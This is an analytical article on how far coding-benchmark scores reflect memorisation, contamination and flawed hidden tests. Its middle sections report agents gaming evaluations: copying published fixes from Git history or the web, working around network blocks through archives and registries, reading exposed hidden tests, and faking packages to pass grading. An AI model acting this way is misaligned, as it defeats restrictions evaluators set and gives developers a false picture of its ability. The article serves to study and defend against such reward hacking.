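Claude Opus 4.6 led the February board with 65.3%, compared with 78.2% in Vals AI's run of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 scored 64.4% and 75.8%, while gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI, scored about 33% on both. The two boards use different scaffolds. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* offers a closer comparison because it used the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, to run GPT-5.4-mini on both Verified and fresh tasks. The model resolved 46.8% of the Verified tasks and 17.3% of the fresh ones.

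Scores on fresh tasks also vary widely from month to month. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, resolved 37.9% of SWE-rebench's January tasks and 58.5% of its February tasks. Between the two results, SWE-rebench removed the worked example from its prompt, lifted an 80-step limit and, for some tasks, began supplying the names of functions that the hidden tests call. This 20.6-point jump is larger than the 11.5-point gap between the model's February score and its 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified. A gap of that size between old and fresh tasks could therefore arise without any memorization.

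### Private repositories

SWE-bench Pro comes from Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks in three splits. The public split has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. Scale AI keeps another 858 tasks, from 12 other open-source repositories, to check later for overfitting. The private split has 276 tasks from 18 codebases that Scale AI bought from startups.

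Each task is built from two consecutive versions of a project, where the second fixes a bug or adds a feature. Experts rewrite the description and add a list of requirements. They also give the names of new functions and classes when the tests depend on them. Deng and colleagues left out small edits, and the average gold patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files.

SWE-Bench Pro argues that its public split resists contamination because the projects in it use licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. These licences may discourage companies from training on the code, but they don't prevent it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have found signs of memorization in the public split. The private split is a much stronger control because its code isn't publicly available.

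Deng and colleagues ran several models in SWE-agent on both splits. The public scores below come from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task, apparently the same limits as in the private runs.

| Model | Public split | Private split | Share of score that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 78% |
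| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 61% |

All five models scored lower on private code. *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale Labs' own leaderboard, presents the private split as a more realistic measure of how well a model generalizes. But Claude Opus 4.1 lost a slightly smaller share of its score than GPT-4o did. If the stronger models led because they knew public projects, they should have lost a much larger share than GPT-4o.

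The drops may also come from the choice of repositories. In the public split, every model resolves fewer than 10% of the tasks in some repositories, while certain models resolve more than 50% in others. If a model's scores across repositories have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between its average on 11 repositories and its average on 18 others has a standard error of 15 × √(1/11 + 1/18), or about 6 points, which is within the range of the drops in the table (1.3 to 10.2 points).

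Later comparisons often mix budgets. *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, which sells access to models and a search tool for coding agents, lists scores from Scale AI's private leaderboard beside public ones. On that page, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 42.7% on public code and 9.1% on private code. The private score comes from a run with the tighter budget, under which the model scored 17.6% on public code, so the budget accounts for about 25 points of the 34-point gap.

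Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a smaller private set of ten tasks in production code licensed from companies. In one task, the agent has to fix a billing service that issues every invoice without tax, so that it applies the right rule for each business. GPT-5.6 Sol, which resolved 96.2% of SWE-bench Verified, succeeded in 16.2% of its runs on Real-SWE. The two benchmarks differ in their scaffolds and in the type of work, since Real-SWE tasks often span several services.

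### Newly written tasks

Engineers can also write a change that nobody has made before. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 such tasks from Toptal, a company that hires out freelance engineers. The engineers chose codebases they knew well, nearly all of them public, and started from recent versions, mostly from August or September 2026. They wrote both the request and the reference solution, and could not reuse a bug that someone had already fixed in public.

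The tasks cover 87 projects and 11 programming languages. The median request is 148 words long, while the median solution changes 471 lines. Toptal keeps 76 of the tasks private. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the repositories are public and probably in the models' training data, so the benchmark rules out recall of specific tasks but not familiarity with the repositories.

The tasks award partial credit. If a task has three criteria worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an agent that meets only the first two scores 0.8. If the task's author marked the third criterion as essential, a cap might reduce that score to 0.6. Some tasks also have absolute conditions, such as not changing the project's own tests, and an agent that breaks one scores zero.

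On Toptal's tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% and Grok 4.6 32.2%. The share of runs with full credit, which is the nearest equivalent to a resolve rate, was 26.6%, 23.4% and 1.0% respectively. Grok 4.6 scored 95.6% on Verified, but the gap is weak evidence of memorization because Toptal selected the final tasks for being difficult for current models.

DeepSWE, by the data company Datacurve, has 113 new tasks in 91 repositories and five languages. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, and the graders check what the program does without requiring a particular implementation. Datacurve runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, as Vals AI does for nearly all its Verified results, which makes the two sets of scores easier to compare.

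VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the DeepSWE scores from May 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE, compared with 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The corresponding scores were 54% and 82.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32% and 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0% and 66.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSWE's own leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 58%, compared with 88.6% on Verified.

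Other recent benchmarks start from real code changes, so a model may have seen a version of the solution. *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), from Snorkel AI, which sells training data and evaluations, has 100 tasks, half of them private, taken from pull requests in 12 repositories. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has maintainers build the tasks in its FrontierCode benchmark from the history of their own projects.

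### Why a lower score is not proof of recall

Within Verified itself, scores fall sharply as tasks get longer. Vals AI groups its results by how long OpenAI's reviewers thought an engineer would need. GPT-5 resolved 84% of the tasks under 15 minutes, 65% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 26% of those between one and four hours. All these tasks are public and most are years old. Memorization may explain some of the 58-point drop, since short fixes are easier to memorize than long ones, but longer tasks are also harder for anyone.

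Most unseen sets contain much longer tasks than Verified. Deng and colleagues count 161 Verified tasks whose fix changes only one or two lines, whereas the gold patches in SWE-bench Pro average over 100 lines. On Pro's public split, models mostly did better in Python and Go than in JavaScript and TypeScript, so moving from a Python-only benchmark to one in several languages can also lower a score.

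Scores also depend on how well the task description matches the tests. When Deng and colleagues withheld the requirements and function names, GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4% on the public split and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to hidden tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI later found that many tasks were broken even with the full descriptions.

The scaffold can change a score by as much as any of these. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran the public split with published fixes inaccessible. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that OpenAI's models scored higher in Codex than in a plain terminal scaffold, by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for GPT-5.

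Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat suggests that mid-tier models had been doing too well on easier and possibly contaminated benchmarks, but weaker models also fall further when tasks merely become harder. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares two versions of Cognition's benchmark. The reference solutions in the newer version change 89% more lines and 67% more files, and its grading is stricter. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the old version to 45.5% on the new one, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, also fell by 26 points.

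In the renaming experiment, all the disguises together lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on Verified by 11.2 points, but the model scored 29.5 points lower on the fresh tasks than on the original Verified tasks. Some of the remaining 18.3 points could come from memorized fixes that the model still recalled despite the disguises. Harder tasks more likely explain most of that difference, because rewriting the code near the bug, which should disrupt a memorized patch, lowered the score by only 2.2 points.

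### Comparing tasks of similar length

Four models have run in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified and on the public and private splits of SWE-bench Pro. The private scores come from Morph's copy of Scale AI's leaderboard. Muse Spark is a model family from Meta.

| Model | Verified, all tasks | Verified, 1–4 hour tasks | Pro, public | Pro, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 74.4% | 40% | 55.0% | 44.7% |
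| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 50% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 43% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 82.0% | 52% | 61.5% | 51.5% |
| Average | 78.2% | 46% | 56.9% | 46.7% |

On average, the models score 31.5 points lower on private code than on Verified as a whole, but about the same as on Verified's longer tasks. Differences in task length could therefore account for the whole drop. The comparison is imprecise because Verified has only 42 of these longer tasks, which gives each score on them a margin of error of about 15 points. The Pro tasks also come with fuller descriptions, which makes them easier, and many are in other programming languages.

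A stricter comparison would keep the project the same and change only the date of the tasks. The original SWE-bench paper compared older and newer tasks in 2023, but Claude 2's scores were too low to reveal much about later models. Liang and colleagues later ran a similar comparison, but models only had to name the right file. Neither comparison matched the issues on difficulty.

### Gains on seen and unseen tasks

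Harder tasks lower the scores of both old and new models, so how much of a gain on SWE-bench carries over to unseen tasks is a better sign of repair skill than the scores themselves.

Percentage points are an imperfect measure of these gains because a model near 100% has little room to improve. The table therefore also compares gains in log-odds, the natural logarithm of passes divided by failures. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is about as large as one from 73% to 88%. If the unseen tasks were all harder by the same amount, better repair skill would raise log-odds roughly as much on them as on SWE-bench.

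| Older → newer model | Seen tasks | Unseen or less exposed tasks | Ratio of gains, points | Ratio of gains, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b → GPT-5.2 | Verified, 33.6 → 75.8 | SWE-rebench, 33.3 → 64.4 | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | Verified, 70.0 → 77.4 | SWE-rebench, 60.0 → 60.7 | 9% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 → GLM-5.1 | Verified, 69.4 → 76.4 | SWE-rebench, 58.7 → 62.7 | 57% | 47% |
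| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Pro public, 4.9 → 25.9 | Pro private, 3.6 → 15.7 | 58% | 84% |
| GPT-4o → Claude Opus 4.1 | Pro public, 4.9 → 22.7 | Pro private, 3.6 → 17.8 | 80% | 101% |
| Muse Spark → 1.1 | Verified, 74.4 → 82.0 | Pro private, 44.7 → 51.5 | 89% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Verified, 78.2 → 82.6 | DeepSWE, 56 → 70 | 318% | 216% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 → 4.8 | Verified, 82.0 → 88.6 | DeepSWE, 54 → 58 | 61% | 30% |
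| Claude Opus 4.8 → 5 | Verified, 88.6 → 97.0 | Senior SWE-Bench, about 44 → 62.1 | 211% | 51% |

The last row relies on Snorkel AI (2026), which reports 62.1% for Claude Opus 5. Snorkel AI calls this a 40% improvement on Claude Opus 4.8, which implies a score of about 44% for the older model.

The median ratio is 74% in points and 61% in log-odds, so more than half of a typical gain also appears on tasks that models are less likely to have seen. Individual ratios are unreliable when the gains are small. On SWE-rebench, one task is worth 1.75 points, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have matched its gain on Verified by solving about four more tasks. The ratios are more reliable in rows with large gains, where they range from 58% to 101%.

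A comparison of more models gives a somewhat lower figure. A straight line fitted to the scores of the 19 models whose names clearly match on the Vals AI and SWE-rebench boards rises by about 0.6 points on SWE-rebench for each point on Verified. Without gpt-oss-120b, which scores far below the rest, it rises by about 0.4.

The shortfall on SWE-rebench may mean that memorization supplied part of the gain on Verified, but flawed tests could also cause the shortfall. The best model solves only 75.4% of the February tasks, even with five attempts at each. If flawed tests make some of the remaining tasks impossible to pass, SWE-rebench scores would understate how much better the stronger models are at repairing code.

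### The rise from 80% to 97%

The evidence is weaker for the newest models. Scale AI's private leaderboard has no scores for any model that scores above 82% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public split of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but those tasks are public too. Some results on newly written and private tasks, however, cover models from this period.

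| Model | Verified | ExpertCrowd-SWE | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 40.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 85.6% | 33.5% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 93.4% | – | 18.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 95.4% | – | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.6% | 32.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | – | 16.2% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash has the lowest score on Verified and the highest on both unseen sets. If the last 15 points on Verified mainly measured repair skill, Grok 4.6 should have scored well above Gemini on the unseen sets too.

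Several other explanations are possible. Vals AI ran the models with default settings, while Vrdoljak and colleagues used high reasoning effort, which may have helped Gemini more. Vrdoljak and colleagues also excluded and reran attempts that reached the step or output limit, 55 by Gemini and two by Grok. Counting those as zeros would lower Gemini's score to about 36%, still ahead of Grok. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so one task can change a model's score by up to ten points. Each model in Real-SWE also ran in a commercial coding tool, usually its developer's own.

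Comparisons between models from the same company look more favourable. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on both Senior SWE-Bench and Verified, although some of the Senior tasks are public. On Real-SWE, which uses private code, OpenAI's success rate in Codex rose from 16.2% (13 of 80 runs) for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33.8% (27 of 80) for GPT-6 Astra, when scores on Verified could hardly rise further.

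## Runs in which the agent looks up the published fix

Tests of memory can miss answer lookup, because an agent that finds the published fix while it works doesn't need to remember it.

### Where the answer is

Developers use Git, a program that stores every past version of a project next to the current files. The agent's copy includes the versions that came after the fix unless the benchmark's software deletes them. An agent with a shell can search those versions for the issue number or a function name. With web access, the agent can also read the merged pull request on GitHub or download a newer release that contains the corrected file.

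*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing bluemonday, a Go library that strips dangerous code from web pages. The task description hinted that an earlier change had caused the fault. Before editing anything, the agent searched the history for the issue's number and found the fix. The paper defends the agent by arguing that a developer would have searched the history too. That is true, but a developer facing an unfixed bug would find only the earlier changes. Looking up a fix is useful at work only when one already exists, such as when a library has corrected the fault in a newer release.

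### From the first reports to new task images

According to Dan and colleagues, people reported the leak in 2025, first in SWE-bench and later in SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench's maintainers then removed the later history from their task images, the ready-made environments that agents run in, and cleaned the images up further in early 2026. Old images that people had already downloaded still contained the leak.

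SWE-bench Pro's images still contained the projects' later history in 2026, when Poolside, a company that develops coding models, noticed that one of its models had jumped 20% on the benchmark over a weekend of training, to about 64%. Its scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. Adams, Patankar and Martin explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the model had been reading fixes in the history. After Poolside removed the later history, agents looked for the projects on GitHub. With GitHub blocked, they tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, the sites from which programmers install software. Not all of these attempts succeeded.

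Poolside was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that pass the tests, so it encourages copying a fix if the copy passes. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in an experiment with Qwen3-32B, which was trained on container images that still contained the fixes. In *SWE-Master* (2026), by contrast, the training environment intercepted searches of the repository history and returned a warning. When the researchers later lifted the restriction, the model's score fell slightly. They think it had never learnt to exploit the history. Whether a model looks up fixes therefore depends on its training as well as its ability.

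### Cursor's audit

The largest published audit comes from Cursor, which sells a coding agent and has its own benchmark, CursorBench, built from code that isn't public. Cursor therefore has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable, although its own model, Composer 2.5, did badly in the study. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, one for each public task. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it.

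In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history. Because 57% of the 731 runs is a larger number of runs than 63% of the successful ones, a few runs that copied the fix must have failed.

Some agents worked out that a fix existed before they looked for it. In one SWE-bench Multilingual task, about a 2019 bug in the data-processing tool jq, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear, and the agent concluded that somebody had already fixed it. Another agent found a web page that displayed the benchmark's hidden tests and the gold patch.

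Jain then reran the benchmark after Cursor replaced each repository's history with a single starting version and blocked network access except to approved package registries. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

Jain gives no figure for how often the auditor was wrong, but the drops depend on what Cursor blocked, not on the auditor's judgement. Removing all the history also removes earlier changes that a developer could legitimately consult, so part of each drop may come from losing ordinary evidence. However, package registries can hold later releases of the project being repaired. Adams and colleagues saw an agent try to get a corrected file from such a release, so Cursor's set-up may have left some fixes accessible.

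### How many passes depended on the lookup

Looking up the fix had a smaller effect on the score than one might expect from the 63% figure. At 87.1%, Opus 4.8 solved about 637 of the 731 tasks, and 63% of those is about 401. With access closed, it solved about 534, a net loss of 103. If all the lost passes came from the 401, the agent could still pass the other 298, or 74%, without looking up the fix.

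That share is an estimate, because Jain reports totals but not which tasks changed. Only 330 tasks lie outside the 401, so at least 204 of the 534 passes with access closed must be among the 401. The share that still passed is therefore at least 51%. It could be well above 74% if some of the lost passes were on tasks where the agent hadn't looked anything up.

In a more direct count on SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that an unnamed frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%). Some of the other 114 might have failed on a second attempt even with GitHub access, since agents' results vary from run to run.

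That variation seems too small to explain most of the losses in a third experiment. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the benchmark that Dan and colleagues discuss, also blocked access to the fixes. For one model, 186 passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should produce closer numbers.

An agent that copies a fix could often have passed without it, perhaps in two thirds to three quarters of cases. Some of the passes that remain with the network closed may come from instance recall rather than repair skill, because the bugs and fixes are public and closing the network doesn't affect the model's memory. Anthropic and OpenAI both found signs of instance recall on SWE-bench Pro. Partial memory could also help an agent look up a fix, because a model that recalls that a bug was fixed can search for that fix.

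### Comparing one model with the next

Looking up the published fix inflates a newer model's gain when that model does it more than the older one. In Jain's full table, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and Opus 4.6 lost only 0.3, both at maximum reasoning effort. GPT models lost 1.1 to 3.8 points, less than Opus 4.8 did at that setting.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division ran a narrower experiment on SWE-bench Pro in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). Their only change was to remove the history after each task's starting point, and they did five runs per model. The table applies the first section's calculation to both studies.

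| Older → newer model | Benchmark and study | Gain with access open | Gain with access closed | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 → 4.8, maximum effort | Multilingual, Jain | 14.8 | 6.0 | 40% |
| Opus 4.6 → 4.8, high effort | Multilingual, Jain | 7.0 | 4.0 | 58% |
| Opus 4.6 → 4.7, maximum effort | Multilingual, Jain | 8.5 | 4.4 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Opus 4.5 | Pro, Gupta and colleagues | 10.3 | 9.6 | 93% |
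| Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | Pro, Gupta and colleagues | 2.9 | −3.1 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | Pro, Gupta and colleagues | 3.5 | −0.1 | None |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Pro, Gupta and colleagues | 3.4 | 0.7 | 20% |

These shares are mostly lower than those in the renaming experiments, where newer models kept their whole lead. For some recent pairs of models, lookup accounts for half or more of the gain. The gains in the last three rows are small, and each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the exact shares mean little. In the Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 row, by contrast, neither model made much use of the later history, and almost all of a ten-point gain remained.

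Stronger models do not always look up fixes more often. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro in Jain's study but 6.9 points in that of Gupta and colleagues, even though the latter blocked less access to the fixes. The prompt is probably one reason for the difference. Gupta and colleagues encourage Claude models to use their tools, with targets such as 50 or more calls, and Jain found that lookup attempts became more common when the instructions told a model to keep working without stopping. Dan and colleagues gave the newer Claude Opus 5 an open network on their repaired tasks, and only 32 of 642 runs contacted a code-hosting site. Their images no longer contained the fixes, and many tasks had clearer instructions, which may have given the agent less reason to search.

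Persistence has a similar effect within one model. In Jain's table, raising Opus 4.8 from low to maximum reasoning effort adds 11.7 points with access open and 7.7 with it closed, so closing access removes about a third of the apparent benefit.

Lookup can't explain the newest models' high scores on repaired public tasks. Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 with the network closed and the fixes removed from the repository history. It may still have memorized those fixes, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. The earlier rise in scores that OpenAI reported on the original public split is harder to interpret. The standard images exposed the fixes at least into 2026, so lookup could explain some of that rise where developers had not blocked access to them.

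### Comparing scaffolds

A scaffold can score higher just because it makes the published fix easier to find. A fixed pipeline such as Agentless gives the model no way to search for the fix, while a shell does, and a high step limit gives it more time to look. Prompts can also make the fix easier to find. Gupta and colleagues told four Qwen models to read a file's history before editing it and to search the whole repository for names in the task. The instructions didn't mention a published fix, yet Qwen3.6 27B's score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. With the ordinary prompt and without the later history, it scored 49.7%.

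In Gupta and colleagues' own scaffold, Qwen3-Coder Next scored 57.8% with the original images, compared with the 44.3% its developer had published, an apparent 13-point gain from scaffold design. With the later history removed, it scored 43.4%. Opus 4.6 went from four points above Anthropic's published figure to three points below it. The published figures come from other set-ups, which may or may not have allowed lookup, so Gupta and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing scores from cleaned images.

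Looking up published fixes probably contributed little to the scaffold gains of 2024. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, scored only 0.2 points lower without access to the repository's commit history, and Gupta and colleagues found no passing run in which it had displayed the commit with the gold patch. The older GPT-4 models were probably not much better at finding fixes, though nobody has checked the early SWE-agent runs in the same way.

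Scaffolds can still differ in score when agents can't access the published fix. In a comparison of three scaffolds by Dan and colleagues, the best and worst scores differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for the weaker Inkling. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) blocked published fixes and found larger differences between scaffolds for small models. GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% in a plain terminal and 52.1% in Codex. Reading the fix through the routes that CAIS blocked can't explain such differences.

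### How evaluators have responded

In its early runs, CAIS found agents using both the repository's history and the network to find the fix. It now hides the original history until grading and gives the agent a new one with a single commit. It also blocks GitHub's main addresses, but warns that the official images in Harbor, the software it uses to run agents, may still let agents find the fix, and that stronger models may find other routes. Epoch AI deletes only the later history, so the agent keeps the evidence a developer would have had.

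Dan and colleagues allow the agent to contact only the server that runs its model. This stopped agents from looking up the published fix but led to new kinds of cheating. Some agents that couldn't download a software package made a fake one outside their patch, and those attempts passed when the grader ran in the same environment. The team now tests each patch on a fresh copy of the project, where attempts that rely on a fake package fail.

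Adams and colleagues point out that blocking the network also has drawbacks, because grading software may need GitHub to install packages and agents have good reasons to read other projects' code. They told the agent not to use online solutions or copy from elsewhere in the project, which reduced lookup but did not end it. The instruction also made the rule explicit, so a developer can fairly penalize an agent for breaking it.

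Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the Git history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It switched to DeepSWE, a benchmark made by Datacurve. VentureBeat reported that an audit Datacurve published in May had found Claude models reading the answers in SWE-bench Pro's Git history. After the switch, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. DeepSWE also has different tasks, so the change in ranking doesn't measure the effect of lookup alone.

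Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now takes another approach for its main repair benchmark, a version of Cognition's FrontierCode. Agents keep their internet access, but an attempt scores zero if a rule-based scan or an AI judge finds that the agent looked up the original solution. The company also publishes the share of attempts that would have passed without this rule.

Counting lookups as failures measures something different from preventing them. Opus 4.8 scored 87% on SWE-bench Pro when it could look up fixes and 73% when it couldn't. If Jain's auditor was right, the agent passed about 236 tasks without retrieving the fix in the run where it could, so counting every lookup as a failure would have given it 32%. That figure is how often it solved a task unaided when the fix was available. The 73% is a much closer estimate of what it can repair when no fix exists, though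 it may still include remembered fixes.

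## Hidden tests that reward knowing the original fix

An agent that remembers the published fix has an advantage even when access to that fix is blocked. The fix and the hidden tests come from the same pull request, and the developers wrote the tests to check their own patch, so some tests depend on details missing from the issue. An agent passes these tests if it remembers the original fix but fails if it repairs the bug in another way.

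A hidden test can still be fair. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If a task asks for a program that reads all valid JSON files, the grader can fairly test the program on a JSON file the agent has never seen. But if the task asks for JSON and CSV support and the grader also checks YAML, the grader has added a requirement.

### A function name and a parameter name

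The task `pylint-dev__pylint-4551` concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. The issue is a request for pyreverse to show type hints, which state what type of value a function expects, as in `a: str`. The merged fix added a function called `get_annotation` to `pylint/pyreverse/utils.py`. The issue doesn't mention this function, but OpenAI points out that one of the test files imports it by name.

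Python runs that import before any test in the file. If an agent put the same logic in an existing function, or called its new one `read_type_hint`, the import fails and so does every test in the file, even if the diagrams are good. Python programmers call these marks annotations, so a model might guess the name, but it would also have to put the function in the right file. A model that has memorized the project's later source code can supply both the name and the location.

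The hidden tests of `django__django-14725` use `edit_only`, the unrequested parameter mentioned earlier, which lets users of a group of forms edit existing records without adding new ones. GPT-5.2 reasoned that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that its copy of Django might be slightly older. It then decided to implement the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did introduce `edit_only` in version 4.1.

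The name describes what the parameter does, so a model could guess it, but a model that was only guessing would not also give a release number. GPT-5.2 could have learned both from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark or even the patch. Removing SWE-bench from the training data would not remove this knowledge, and anyone who wants help with Django 4.1 would want the model to have it.

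### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Both examples come from the audit that OpenAI published when it stopped reporting Verified scores. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 tasks (59.4%).

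In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation, such as a function named `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked behaviour missing from the description. For example, the pull request behind `sympy__sympy-18199` fixed three faults in one function, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

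The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, not to Verified as a whole, as *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) also points out. The audit covered tasks that o3 struggled with, and unfair tests should be more common among these because they make tasks harder to pass. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of Verified, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the 362 remaining tasks.

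GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score on the 500-task benchmark. OpenAI treats these passes as a sign of contamination and argues that models that have seen the tasks are more likely to solve them. The best score had risen 6.0 points in the previous six months, but the 31 passes can't explain that rise unless earlier models failed most of the same tasks. OpenAI published an excerpt of the model's reasoning for only one task, so it is unclear how many passes involved a remembered detail and how many a sensible guess.

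### How many tasks depend on unstated details

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) searched whole benchmarks for such tests. They gave two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, but not the repository or the gold patch. They asked each judge whether the tests would accept every correct fix that a competent developer might write from the description. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both judges found a reasonable fix that the fail-to-pass tests would reject.

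On 206 tasks whose status was known from human audits and agents' results, this method flagged 89% of the tasks with overly specific tests and 4% of those without. These were clear cases, so the judges are probably less accurate on borderline ones. The method flagged 117 of all 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks (35%).

One flagged task, `django-16667`, concerns a date field that crashes when someone submits an extremely large number. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly `"0-0-0"`. The obvious repair is to treat the number like any other invalid date, in which case Django returns the submitted values. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* describes 15 patches for what appears to be the same task. Thirteen added the error to the existing handler for invalid dates, and none of the 15 passed.

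On average, the top 30 submissions to the Verified leaderboard resolved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Harder tasks were more likely to be flagged, but the gap was more than 50 percentage points even among tasks of similar difficulty.

To see whether the rejected patches were correct, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests. The new tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the gold patch and every earlier passing patch that the researchers reran. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests, 61% now passed. In one of these, the agent had stored the maximum length of a username as the text `"255"`, which produces the same web page as the number 255 that the original test required.

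Loosening any test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu also loosened the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are presumably wrong too. When Claude could decline to change the tests and wasn't shown the judges' findings, its changes let 49% of the patches on flagged tasks pass, and it changed no tests on the unflagged tasks. This supports the judges' flags, although Claude was one of the judges.

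A small check by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests a much lower rate of wrongly rejected patches. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one of those tasks. In Aggarwal and Hu's data, by contrast, the patches that passed after loosening make up about a third of all failures by the top 30.

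METR's sample had only 27 tasks, so the true share could be almost 20%. The maintainers were also deciding whether to merge each patch, so they could reject one that fixed the bug but was badly written. METR's figure is therefore probably too low as a measure of unfair tests, and Aggarwal and Hu's is probably too high.

### An 80% score on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for Verified, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after auditing Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents with access to the repositories investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review of the 286, with five engineers per task, OpenAI counted 249 as broken (34.1%).

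Some of the broken tasks are too easy, because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. In the agent review, 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks fell into this group, and it was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of tasks. The other broken tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions.

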